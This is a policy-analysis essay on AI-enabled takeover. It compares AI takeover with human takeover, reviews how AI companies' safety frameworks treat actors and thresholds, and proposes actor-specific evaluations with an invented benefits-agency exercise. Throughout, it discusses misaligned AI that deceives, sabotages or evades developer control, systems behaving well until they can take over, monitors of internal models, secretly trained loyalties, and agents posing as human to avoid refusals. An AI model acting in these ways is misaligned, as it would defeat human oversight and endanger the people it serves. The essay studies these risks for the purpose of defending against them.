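The claim that human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as AI takeover was an assumption for the sake of argument. In a Forethought article comparing the two, Davidson leans towards thinking human takeover would be worse. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest and can monitor them much more closely. An AI system that took over would have failed to learn not to seize power, but it might still have learned many other good values. A person who took over could be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson thinks is less likely for AI. He also expects AI to make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

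Davidson acknowledges several weaknesses in this argument. People know much less about the values of future AI systems than about human values, so the worst AI systems could be far worse than the average one. Developers may also train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward getting the work done, and those systems might use the future for something with almost no value to people. A human ruler with total power and plenty of everything might also have less reason to treat others badly.

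In the discussion of Forethought's article, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued that Davidson's view is right if alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) is easy, but wrong if it is hard. Hubinger expected developers to rely more on training that rewards results, which would probably make alignment harder. His objection is important because most AI takeovers would happen if alignment is hard, when AI systems are least likely to have good values. Suppose easy and hard alignment are equally likely, and the chance of AI takeover is 2% in the easy case and 30% in the hard case. Then 94% of takeovers would happen in the hard case.

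Other commenters doubted that good behaviour in training shows much about a system's values, because a sufficiently capable system would behave well whatever its goals were, at least until it had a chance to take over. Training has also produced unintended goals. One system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead.

The strongest reason to think AI takeover would be worse than human takeover is that it seems more likely to cause human extinction. Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, and even a cruel dictator usually wants something from other people. An AI system with unintended goals might have no use for them. One commenter objected that a dictator with AI workers and companions might lack the practical reasons past dictators had to keep others alive. But if some people survived under a dictator, they or their descendants might eventually get a better government.

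Greenblatt guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people then alive would die, and the chance of literal extinction would be about 25%. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he calls the topic very speculative and says he thinks moderate disagreements about such figures should rarely change what people do.

A takeover could shape the future for a very long time, so the comparison involves more than deaths. Some commenters expected a dictator to care mainly about what happened near him, which might leave people in distant parts of space free to live well. Others thought that someone who wanted total power would claim the resources there too.

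How much of the future's value human takeover would lose affects whether it could be worth welcoming as a way to prevent AI takeover. If it lost 60% instead of 10%, more than 60% of the additional human takeovers would have to replace AI takeovers for the increase to help, even if the human rulers never lost power to AI. If Davidson is right that human takeover would be worse than AI takeover, the increase would not help even if every additional human takeover replaced an AI takeover.

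## How current evaluations describe the actor

A president, a general or the head of an AI company may need less capable AI to take over a state than anyone else, but the leading AI companies mostly test for danger from people with far fewer resources. Each company has a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities would be dangerous, how the company tests for them, and what it does when a model has them. The frameworks use capability levels as thresholds, but many of these levels don't specify an actor, and none specifies the actor's chance of success.

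Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a year older. OpenAI also wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

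The table lists the main thresholds. "None" means the threshold describes only what the model can do. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | Actor | Outcome | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Catastrophic damage | Filters on harmful requests, vetted access, protection against theft |
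| Anthropic: new chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | The same protections for more kinds of use |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The AI system, when people rely on it heavily | Sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Regular public assessments of the risk |
| Anthropic: automated research | The company's own researchers, whom AI could replace | Dangerously fast progress in AI and other fields | Logs of all important AI development, stronger security, outside review |
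| OpenAI: biology, High | Novices | Known biological or chemical threats | Protection against misuse before release |
| OpenAI: biology, Critical | Experts, or nobody | A highly dangerous new threat | No further development until OpenAI has set safeguards |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | None | Many more cyberattacks | Protection against misuse before release, and against misaligned AI in large-scale internal use |
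| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | None | Attacks on many well-defended systems | No further development until OpenAI has set safeguards |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | OpenAI's researchers | Faster AI research | Stronger security |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | None | AI progress about five times as fast as in 2024 | No further development until OpenAI has set safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | Severe harm | Stronger security, and a review before release |
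| Google DeepMind: cyberattacks | None | Severe harm | The same |
| Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation | None | Changed beliefs and behaviour that lead to severe harm | The same |
| Google DeepMind: stealth | The AI system | Loss of human control | Regular risk assessments that include internal use |
| Google DeepMind: faster or automated AI research | Google's researchers, for full automation | AI progress too fast to manage | Still stronger security, and a review before release or risky internal use |

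Every outside attacker in the table is trying to make a weapon. The main cybersecurity frameworks do not specify an attacker, although OpenAI's governance document describes nearly the same capability as the company's High threshold and adds that this capability helps "small organizations". State weapons programmes currently have no threshold of their own. Anthropic added one in March 2025 for models that could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources, but its current policy instead describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities.

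When the companies assess AI research, they do consider a very strong actor, namely themselves. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Google DeepMind says it does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it can learn from its own progress. But in these thresholds, the company is a user who benefits from AI, not a possible attacker.

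Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI comes closest to taking starting resources into account. Anthropic calls it a "capability or usage threshold", and it applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets, even if those systems have only a moderate ability to act alone and deceive people. The same model could therefore fall below the threshold in an isolated test and above it once it helps to train its successor. None of the frameworks has a similar threshold for human users, which would depend on what the user already controls.

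### Why companies worry about novices

Evaluating novices makes sense when the danger comes from large numbers of people. In an invented example, a public model has a million users, and one in 100,000 of them would build a biological weapon if they could. If the model raises each of these ten people's chances of success by one percentage point, the expected number of attacks rises by 0.1. Twenty employees have access to a version without safeguards, and one in a thousand such people would misuse it. If that version raises their chances by the same amount, the expected number of attacks rises by only 0.0002.

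Anthropic used similar reasoning in May 2025, when it decided that one of its security standards did not need to stop sophisticated insiders. The biological threats it was considering involved large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, and the few employees who might be able to steal the model added little to that risk.

The same reasoning gives the opposite answer for a takeover. Suppose the model raises a malicious user's chance of taking over a state by one in 100 million and a malicious insider's by five percentage points. The users then add one ten-millionth to the expected number of takeovers, while the insiders add one thousandth, or 10,000 times as much.

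Google DeepMind's treatment of small releases has the same limitation. When the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers how widely it will release the model, because small or private deployments may be much less dangerous than public ones. It may skip the usual capability assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. This makes sense for a weapon that any one of a million people might build, but not for the danger from exclusive access, which a wider release would reduce.

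### What the tests compare

The companies measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares the help its models give novices with the help novices could get from tools available in 2021. For Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI.

A fixed baseline, such as 2021, keeps a threshold from rising as other AI improves. If every company released an equally dangerous model, each could still cross the threshold, even though none added much to what the others offered. This is useful for biological weapons, because having the same chatbot as the attacker does not protect a victim. But a comparison with 2021 does not show whether a plotter has a capability lead over the army or the police.

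The experiments on biological uplift use yet another baseline, usually people with only the internet. For the virus-recovery plans that CSIS described, AI multiplied non-experts' odds of success by 4.7. What this means in practice depends on how many would have succeeded anyway:

| Success with only the internet | Success with 4.7 times the odds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 82% |

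The same odds ratio could therefore mean that AI helps three or four more people in every hundred, or more than thirty. Even with a feasible plan, making a weapon takes several more steps. OpenAI's threshold for novices requires that a model give them enough help to create a known threat, so a study of written plans can only be part of the evidence.

The laboratory trial that found no significant benefit for novices is reassuring about the mid-2025 models it tested, but with only 153 participants it could have missed a large relative increase in a low success rate. If 5% of novices succeeded without AI and 10% succeeded with it, a trial with about 76 people in each group would usually fail to detect the doubling. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

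When tests leave doubt about whether a model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI reports sometimes treating it as if it has. This allows for uncertainty about the model's capability, but the threshold still describes the same actor.

OpenAI's governance document gives help for experts a lower priority than help for novices. Its lowest CBRN tier includes models that give experts minor uplift, along with models that are hardly better than a search engine. A model that meaningfully helps novices is in the second tier, while help for experts puts a model in the third tier only if it involves a highly dangerous new threat. This ranking suits attacks that many novices might attempt, but it could underrate a small improvement for someone who is already close to succeeding, the concern Chan and colleagues raised about states.

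Companies already give the imagined attacker generous access to the model. OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse, with the best available tools and the highest settings. If it plans to release a model for download, it may also test what users could do by training the model further. It treats the results as a lower limit on what the model can do, because people may find better ways to use it later.

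In OpenAI's biological tests, the attacker has no resources besides the model. The tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include whether a model can order materials online. They partly examine whether a model can help a novice overcome a lack of money, skill and equipment. A general planning a coup has different problems, such as keeping other brigades in their barracks, and a model could be excellent at solving them without doing well on any of these tests.

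### Matching security to the thief

Companies already match one kind of safeguard to an attacker's resources. RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale in 2024 for protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need in order to run it. The scale describes five classes of attacker:

| Class | Who might attack | Resources for one operation |
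|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million and several months |
| 4 | Leading states' ordinary cyber operations | Up to $10 million and a year |
| 5 | Leading states' highest-priority operations | Up to $1 billion and several years |

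Each class of attacker has a matching security level. A company at level 3 should probably be able to stop a criminal syndicate, but not a determined state. Whether a model is secure therefore depends on the attacker, just as the capability threshold does.

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its most serious thresholds. For CBRN, it chose level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It argues that the people who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to mount a class 3 attack. For automated AI research, it recommends level 4, because anyone with enough computing power could use a stolen model to quickly develop far more powerful ones.

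The CBRN argument assumes that the thief and the user have similar resources, but they may be different actors. For example, a state could steal a model and publish it, giving novices a model they could not have stolen themselves. Google DeepMind recognises that a leak could be very damaging, but decided that the extra protection at level 2 was enough. Anthropic recommends basing security on the strongest plausible attacker not restrained by a credible safety regime, and suggests roughly level 4 for both new weapons and automated research.

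RAND's scale has an important limit as a template for takeover tests, because it grades the ability to steal an AI model, and some of the people who need the least AI capability to seize power would not have to steal one. The head of an AI company already has the weights, and a president may be able to buy access or order a company to provide it. Some security measures would still restrain a company's leaders. At level 3, for example, Google DeepMind may add controls that prevent any one person from gaining access alone, so an executive would need an accomplice.

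### Whether a seizure of power would count

No threshold in the table has a coup, a self-coup or any other human takeover of a state as its outcome. OpenAI's rules for choosing which dangers to track help explain why. A danger must be plausible, measurable and severe. The actor must not already be able to cause it with older tools at the same scale or cost, and the harm must be immediate or irreversible.

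A takeover is by definition hard to undo, but it may not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A president could use AI to dissolve parliament and rule by decree without causing either. OpenAI might also struggle to measure the danger.

Requiring the danger to be new could also exclude the most dangerous actors. A general in a country where coups are common could seize power without AI, so a model that raised his chance from 40% to 60% might not create a new danger under this rule. A model that let a company head overpower an established democracy clearly would. But OpenAI's rule covers the scale and cost of the harm as well as the actor, so a coup that had become much cheaper or easier could still count as new.

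The definition in OpenAI's governance document has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A violent coup could easily meet it, but state capture probably would not, because it may happen through hundreds of appointments and contracts, none of which causes that much harm on its own.

Some thresholds cover abilities that a plotter could use. OpenAI chose its Critical threshold for cybersecurity partly because a single actor might hack military or industrial systems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Safeguards against such attacks would also make it harder for an outsider to hack an army's weapons as part of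 a coup.

Manipulation is closer to politics. OpenAI's governance document includes election interference and other efforts to undermine democratic processes, but defines no tiers for them. OpenAI considers these risks easier to address by monitoring use after release than by testing the model beforehand. It had already dropped persuasion from its main framework in 2025, because the harm did not fit its definition of severe and many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It still forbids using its products for political campaigning or lobbying.

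Google DeepMind has kept a threshold for manipulation that it calls exploratory. A model would reach it by substantially and systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in important situations, enough that severe harm could result. If AI becomes good at persuasion before strategy, as Davidson expects, this threshold may give early warning that politicians could use AI to seize power, but not that a president who needs only obedient software could.

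Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closer than any of the other thresholds to describing a world takeover, because it mentions "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". The policy lists energy, robotics and weapons development among the relevant fields, but for now Anthropic tests only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and likely to speed up everything else. Forethought's scenario of a private drone army also starts with automated research, so this threshold might give some warning of it.

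### The developer's own leaders

Of the three companies, only Anthropic pairs its thresholds with a safeguard that explicitly covers its chief executive. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, every leading developer restrict and monitor its own staff, "up to and including the company's CEO". The developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious insider with the greatest possible access could not use the model to do much more catastrophic harm. This argument should account for the fewer restrictions on internal tools and the possibility that an insider might secretly alter a model.

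But Anthropic makes this recommendation to the whole industry and does not promise to follow it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing if it could not implement the required safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do from what it thinks all developers should do. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

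One exception matters for takeover. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The argument should follow Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, which include the restrictions on the chief executive. The promise therefore applies when the company has a large lead, which is also when its leaders would have the most exclusive access. It lapses if Anthropic stops believing its lead is significant.

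Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes collecting logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by human insiders and AI systems. The search could reveal an attempt to train a secret loyalty into a model. Whether it would stop a chief executive from doing so depends on who runs the search and who can act on the results.

The chief executive also has a large role in deciding whether a model is safe enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision on each risk report. They must then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Both must approve it if Anthropic's case depends heavily on competitors already posing similar risks. At least 200 employees see the full version, so a chief executive who wanted to hide a dangerous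 model would have to mislead many people or leave the model out of the report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which could include a secret loyalty, to be low. It gives this claim less than a page, compared with about twelve pages on whether severe misalignment could be present throughout a model without anyone knowing. The difference in length shows where Anthropic has concentrated its analysis, but it isn't evidence about which claim is right.

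Google DeepMind, by contrast, considers background checks, access restrictions and its other basic controls enough to deal with the risk that staff will misuse models at its current CBRN, cyber and manipulation thresholds. These controls may be enough for an engineer who wants to build a weapon, but a background check is less useful against a long-serving executive who can approve exceptions to the restrictions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, also criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little external accountability.

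OpenAI requires its approach to Critical models to withstand malicious actors both inside and outside the company. But its internal safety group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. This arrangement works best when the malicious insider is not one of those leaders. If the chief executive is misusing the model, the committee has to find out from someone who does not depend on him.

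### Government customers

None of the thresholds describes a government customer as an attacker. Governments appear mostly as possible thieves, sources of expertise, or authorities that a company should warn about a dangerous model. Anthropic comes closest in its recommendations on automated research, which cover users "backed by top-tier states". Read literally, this phrase could include the developer's own government, but the safeguards Anthropic suggests are mainly against jailbreaks and theft, and a government that buys a model may need neither.

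Vetting users could give a government more access than the public has. Anthropic lets some trusted users bypass the filters that block dangerous biological requests. OpenAI allows a company to argue that a model is safe because the people who can use it will not cause the harm in question. A defence ministry could easily pass a check for terrorism risk, but that would be little evidence of whether a president might later use the same model to spy on judges or plan the arrest of opposition leaders.

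Anthropic's policy assigns one official to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. During this review, the company could ask what a government customer already controls. But because the policy has no threshold for seizing power, a contract to automate a police force could be consistent with it.

### Models that stay inside the company

Because a company head can use a model before its release, rules on internal use matter more for him than for any outsider.

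Google DeepMind requires protection against misuse only when it deploys a model externally. For AI research and misalignment, it also reviews internal deployments it considers high-risk. A model that was very good at hacking could therefore need safeguards against misuse by the public but only the basic controls on use by the company's own staff. The company would review internal use of the same model if it thought the model might act against human wishes.

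Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models when they could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. They always cover any model that the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research on the date the report covers. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses these greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Building a private army would take much longer than that, but an actor could carry out a cyberattack or try to mislead an army's commanders within 30 days.

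OpenAI's framework applies to important AI agents even if only its own staff use them, and it requires safeguards for Critical models during development. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks and began monitoring research models that use tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). From 7 August, this monitoring covered all use of Astra with tools. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

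These measures make it harder for a model to act without permission, but they may be less effective when a person with authority gives the order. If a chief executive told a research team to train the next model to put his instructions first, the team's use of computers, staff and data could all be authorised. Monitors would need to recognise that the order itself was illegitimate.

The laws have a similar gap. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. California requires large developers to publish a framework and to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI says its governance document covers internal models "in some cases", where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. The rule covers a model that evades its developer's control,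 but it may not cover one that obeys a chief executive, because that model is still under the developer's control.

New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time, The Paypers reported in November 2026. Reporting deadlines help most when a company wants to report what happened. If its leaders are responsible for the incident, the state will probably learn of it from employees, so California's whistleblower protections are more relevant to human takeover than its publication requirements.

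## Should evaluations depend on who deploys the system?

A company's tests of whether a model helps novices give the same result whether the customer is a student or a defence ministry. The argument that evaluations should depend on who deploys the system relies on four claims: that risk depends on the actor and the model together, that a single threshold hides this, that companies test least for the actors best placed to seize power, and that specifying the actor would change what companies and governments decide.

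If a company sets a single capability threshold based on what a novice would need to seize power, it will be too high for a general, who could do so with a less capable model. Basing the threshold on the general would restrict a model that is harmless in almost anyone else's hands. For takeover, companies test least for the best-placed actors, since none of the main frameworks includes a seizure of power as an outcome.

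The claim about decisions is the easiest to dispute, because a company that would withhold a dangerous model from everyone gains little from knowing which actor makes it dangerous. The information is more useful if the company might release the model with safeguards, since different actors call for different ones. Filters on public requests can stop a novice but do little about a chief executive who can switch them off. Restraining that executive takes another safeguard, such as requiring two people to approve any unmonitored use, which has no effect on the novice. Giving a model to courts and legislators could reduce the danger from a president while slightly increasing the danger from everyone else.

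### What to measure

Carter Musheno, an intern at CSIS, lists six things that a dangerous-capability evaluation should measure:

1. The harmful outcome, and the point at which it becomes feasible
2. The actor, and what that actor already has
3. Which of the actor's bottlenecks the model eases or eliminates
4. How much faster, larger, more reliable or harder to detect the harm becomes, and how much less expertise it takes
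5. What still depends on people or on physical limits
6. Whether defenders could use the same capability

Companies already test for bottlenecks and for changes in the expertise required. But they describe the actor only briefly, often in a word or two such as "novices", and their uplift studies rarely give defenders access to a model too.

Musheno wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to develop tests for specific actors with the Departments of Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services, other agencies, and independent experts. This makes sense for weapons, where these departments have the expertise. But someone other than these agencies would have to write the part of the test that covers a self-coup, because it would describe what a president could do with AI, and the agencies are under the president's authority.

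### A sample evaluation

An evaluation of this kind could start with an outcome that is safe to simulate but close to something a plotter needs. Getting officials to carry out an unlawful order is a good candidate, because a president, a general and a company head all need some people to comply until AI can replace them. The details and numbers in this example are invented.

The test uses a fictional benefits agency with ten offices. The person taking it has one day to get at least six offices to cut off payments to a town because it voted against the government. The agency's rules forbid this. Volunteers play the office heads. They lose part of their fee if they obey an unlawful order or refuse a lawful one, so they have a reason to check whether an order is lawful. An inspector can cancel the order if she discovers it in time.

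The evaluators then profile each actor's resources. The agency head stands in for a head of government. He can give orders to every office and dismiss two office heads during the day. He uses the version of the model that the agency bought, with its normal safeguards. The supplier's chief executive stands in for the head of an AI company. He has no authority over the offices, but his company runs the software that advises them, and he can use a version of the model that almost never refuses.

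Next, the evaluators work out what each actor lacks. The agency head lacks a legal justification that the office heads would believe, and he doesn't have time to answer ten sets of objections at once. The chief executive lacks authority, so he would have to change the software's advice without anyone noticing.

The evaluators can test separately whether the model supplies each missing input, and then run the whole exercise with and without the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a Frontier Model Forum report on industry practice, calls these methods bottleneck assessments and threat simulation assessments. It illustrates both with novices attempting a biological attack, but they could work equally well with other actor profiles.

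The Frontier Model Forum also describes a less resource-intensive method, which compares a new model with an older one that a company has already judged safe enough to release. This method would be unreliable here. The older model may have been safe because of who was using it, so an equally capable model could still be dangerous once a ministry relies on it.

Evaluators should assign participants to the two profiles at random, so that differences in the results come from the actors' resources rather than the participants' talent. They could then repeat some attempts with retired officials and executives to see whether experience matters.

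Finally, the evaluators repeat the exercise with four models, from A (the weakest) to D (the strongest). In half of the attempts with each model, the defenders (the office heads and the inspector) can use it too. The table gives the share of attempts that succeed.

| Profile | Defenders | No model | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency head | Without AI | 20% | 35% | 55% | 70% | 85% |
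| Agency head | With the same model | 20% | 25% | 30% | 40% | 55% |
| Chief executive | Without AI | 2% | 5% | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| Chief executive | With the same model | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 20% |

For an even chance of seizing power, the agency head needs at least model B if the defenders have no AI, and model D if they have the same model. The chief executive needs model D if the defenders have no AI, and none of the four models is enough if they do. For a one-in-ten chance, the agency head needs no AI, while the chief executive needs at least model B or C, depending on whether the defenders have AI.

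Results like these could change a supplier's decision. Suppose the agency wants to buy model B, and tests on novices have shown no danger. The profiles show that model B would raise the agency head's chance of success from 20% to 55% if he alone had it, but only to 30% if the office heads and the inspector had it too. The supplier could agree to the sale on the condition that all of them get access.

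The evaluators would need to run the exercise many times. With 100 attempts, a success rate of 55% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so they could not be confident that the true rate was above 50%. With 400 attempts, the margin falls to about five points. The table has 18 combinations of profile, model and defence, so 400 attempts at each would take 7,200 one-day exercises, and volunteers would spend 72,000 days in total playing office heads. AI systems would therefore have to play most of the officials, and the evaluators would use human volunteers to check whether the AI officials were too obedient or too suspicious.

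### How far to trust the results

Nobody can rehearse a takeover realistically, because volunteers who may lose part of a fee don't face the same risk as officers who may lose their lives. Real officers' decisions also depend on what they think thousands of colleagues will do. CSIS acknowledges that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce military systems or real crises, and recommends that evaluators state these limits with their results.

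Such an exercise could still help evaluators compare models and actors even if its success rates were far from the real ones, but only if the errors are similar for each actor, which they may not be. Officials might fear a president much more than a software supplier, so an exercise whose participants feel no real fear could understate the president's advantage.

Evaluators may also fail to get the best performance from a model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A test can therefore show that a model has an ability, but a failure is only weak evidence that the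 model lacks it.

When evaluators get less out of a model than an actor could, they overestimate the capability that actor needs to seize power, and the error is probably largest for the best-placed actors. A small team of evaluators can probably get as much out of a model as a novice can. It is much less likely to match a government or the company that trained the model, so it may wrongly conclude that those actors need a more capable model.

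State secrecy makes this harder to correct. Barnett and Thiergart point out that states' most advanced abilities are classified, so evaluators cannot know how much skill and equipment to assume. They suggest that these states might not bother to get the most out of AI that is no better than their own experts. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2024, because models can now find previously unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

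Secrecy is a bigger problem for tests of cyberattacks and weapons than for tests of self-coups. A president's power to appoint judges, dismiss generals and declare emergencies is mostly set out in public law, and the history of coups shows which of these powers matter. When evaluators are unsure of an actor's resources, they could test a weak and a strong version of the actor's profile and report the AI capability threshold for each. Evaluators with security clearances could narrow the range, but they would usually work for the government they were assessing.

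### When the deployer changes

Someone could copy, steal or resell a model after the evaluation, and the new holder might have very different resources. Barnett and Thiergart warn that once a model's weights leak, attackers can use it much as the evaluators did.

A thief gains only the model, so a criminal who steals the agency's software does not gain the power to dismiss its staff. If evaluators have already tested several profiles, they can look up the new holder's threshold instead of starting again, but only if somebody notices the theft or sale. No evaluation can include every possible buyer, and if anyone can download the model, the company has to assume that every actor will have it.

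The deployer's resources can also change while the model stays the same. A minister may become president, or an AI company may win a contract to run an army's drones. CSIS recommends that government agencies require a new assessment after a material change in a model's performance. A large change in the deployer's resources is an equally good reason to require a new assessment.

These problems matter least when the deployer is known and outsiders cannot easily get the model. Actor-specific tests are therefore most useful for a company's internal use of its own models and for large government contracts. For an ordinary public release, a test based on novices is still a reasonable starting point.

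### Who would run the tests

If AI companies ran these tests themselves, their staff would have to judge their own leaders. An employee might have to report that the chief executive was closer to being able to seize power than any outside user, and then ask the chief executive to approve restrictions on himself. Judging customers would be awkward too, because a defence ministry might switch to a supplier that scrutinised it less.

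Outside evaluators could avoid some of this by writing one set of profiles and applying it to every company. CSIS wants Congress to pay for independent evaluators' access to models and for secure places to test them. Congress has its own interests, but it does not answer to the president or to the head of an AI company.

Naming officials as possible threats is also political. If a test showed that a sitting president needed only model B to seize power, his opponents would use the result against him, and he might dismiss the evaluators. The evaluators could reduce this risk by describing offices instead of people and by writing the profiles before an election, so that the same profile applies to whoever wins.

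Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders would have good reason to support protections against AI-enabled coups if they did not know what position they would hold. This argument is weaker for a leader who already holds office and expects to keep it. Forethought also advises building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. This advice may be more useful, because a legislature could then commission tests that a president would rather avoid.

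Detailed results could also help a plotter, because they would show the agency head which kind of help from AI was most valuable and which model he needed. Evaluators could publish the thresholds and keep the methods and transcripts secret, but then outsiders could not check the work. PowerBench, a test of how models respond to people seeking power, faced a milder version of this problem. It releases all of its requests but almost none of the models' answers. PowerBench accepts that its results could help users find wordings that models refuse less often, because developers cannot correct a bias that nobody has measured.

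### Assuming the best-placed actor

A simpler approach would be to test every model as if the best-placed plausible actor were going to use it. The company would not have to predict who would buy or steal the model, and it could not make the test easier to pass by assuming a weak attacker.

But the best-placed actor may be able to seize power without AI. In the sample evaluation, the agency head succeeds in 20% of attempts without a model, so a rule capping anyone's chance of success at 10% would fail every model, even one that made no difference. The rule would instead have to limit how much a model adds to that chance. With a limit of ten percentage points, models A and B would both fail if only the agency head had them, but pass if the defenders had them too.

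Withholding a model from the public for this reason could also backfire, because the actors best placed to seize power might keep their access while potential defenders lost theirs. This assumption is therefore more useful for deciding how to control powerful users than for deciding whether to release a model publicly.

### Testing whether a model will help

A model's ability to help with a coup matters less if the model refuses to help. Some developers already address this in documents that describe how their models should behave. *PowerBench* notes that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models opposes helping to concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. Evaluators don't have to simulate a coup to test whether models follow such rules.

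*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models from US and Chinese developers on 576 requests for help with shifting power. Models refused 3.1% of requests from users who wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5% from users who wanted another party to lose power, and 23.6% from users who wanted to take another party's power for themselves. For this last group, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society.

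The researchers also varied the user's existing power, describing users as newcomers, established or dominant. This made no detectable difference to refusals within any one type of request. When they combined all the requests for power, each step up in the user's existing power multiplied the odds of refusal by 1.36. At that rate, a model that refused 10% of newcomers would refuse about 17% of dominant users. Models may therefore be slightly more careful with powerful people, but the evidence is fairly weak.

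When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that models would refuse to help it take someone else's power were about twice as high as for a human. This caution could slow an AI system trying to recruit other systems, but Martorell and colleagues point out that it also gives agents a reason to pretend to be human. A general could similarly hide his position by claiming to be a student.

The test covers only a model's first answer, and none of the requests involved illegal means. It was also run with the models' reasoning switched off, and a preliminary check of eight models suggested that models refuse less often when they reason. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to an officer who split a coup into many ordinary tasks.

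Two other tests focus on a particular kind of deployer. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models using more than 2,100 real examples of authoritarian states' attempts to influence public opinion abroad. Most of the models would help with this kind of work at least some of the time. But a state also needs an audience, and the test does not measure how much a model adds to the media channels and fake accounts a state may already have.

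*AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings, includes a case in which the deployer gives the model hidden instructions to encourage obedience to authority, present dissent as a threat and conceal the instructions from users. This resembles a government that gives its citizens a helpful public assistant and secretly controls how it describes the opposition.

Tests of willingness need to include both lawful and unlawful requests from powerful people. Evaluators could give a model two orders to detain the same legislator, one with a valid court warrant and one without. Obeying both orders would make the model dangerous, but refusing both would make it of little use to a police force. Some cases should involve conflicting authorities, as in Forethought's example of a military system that developers train to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first.

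These tests offer the least protection against company heads, who are not limited to the public version of a model.

### Limiting access and use by contract

A contract can restrict a known customer even if no one has measured how capable an AI that customer would need to seize power. Forethought recommends that developers include rules against helping with coups in their terms for government customers. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

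Limiting how much one person can direct would directly limit that person's starting resources. Suppose a president would need 30% of an army's automated units to hold the capital. If the army's rules let no single official command more than 10%, the president would need at least two other officials to cooperate, however capable the AI was. The rule would fail if the president could choose those officials, or if one company could secretly control the software in every unit.

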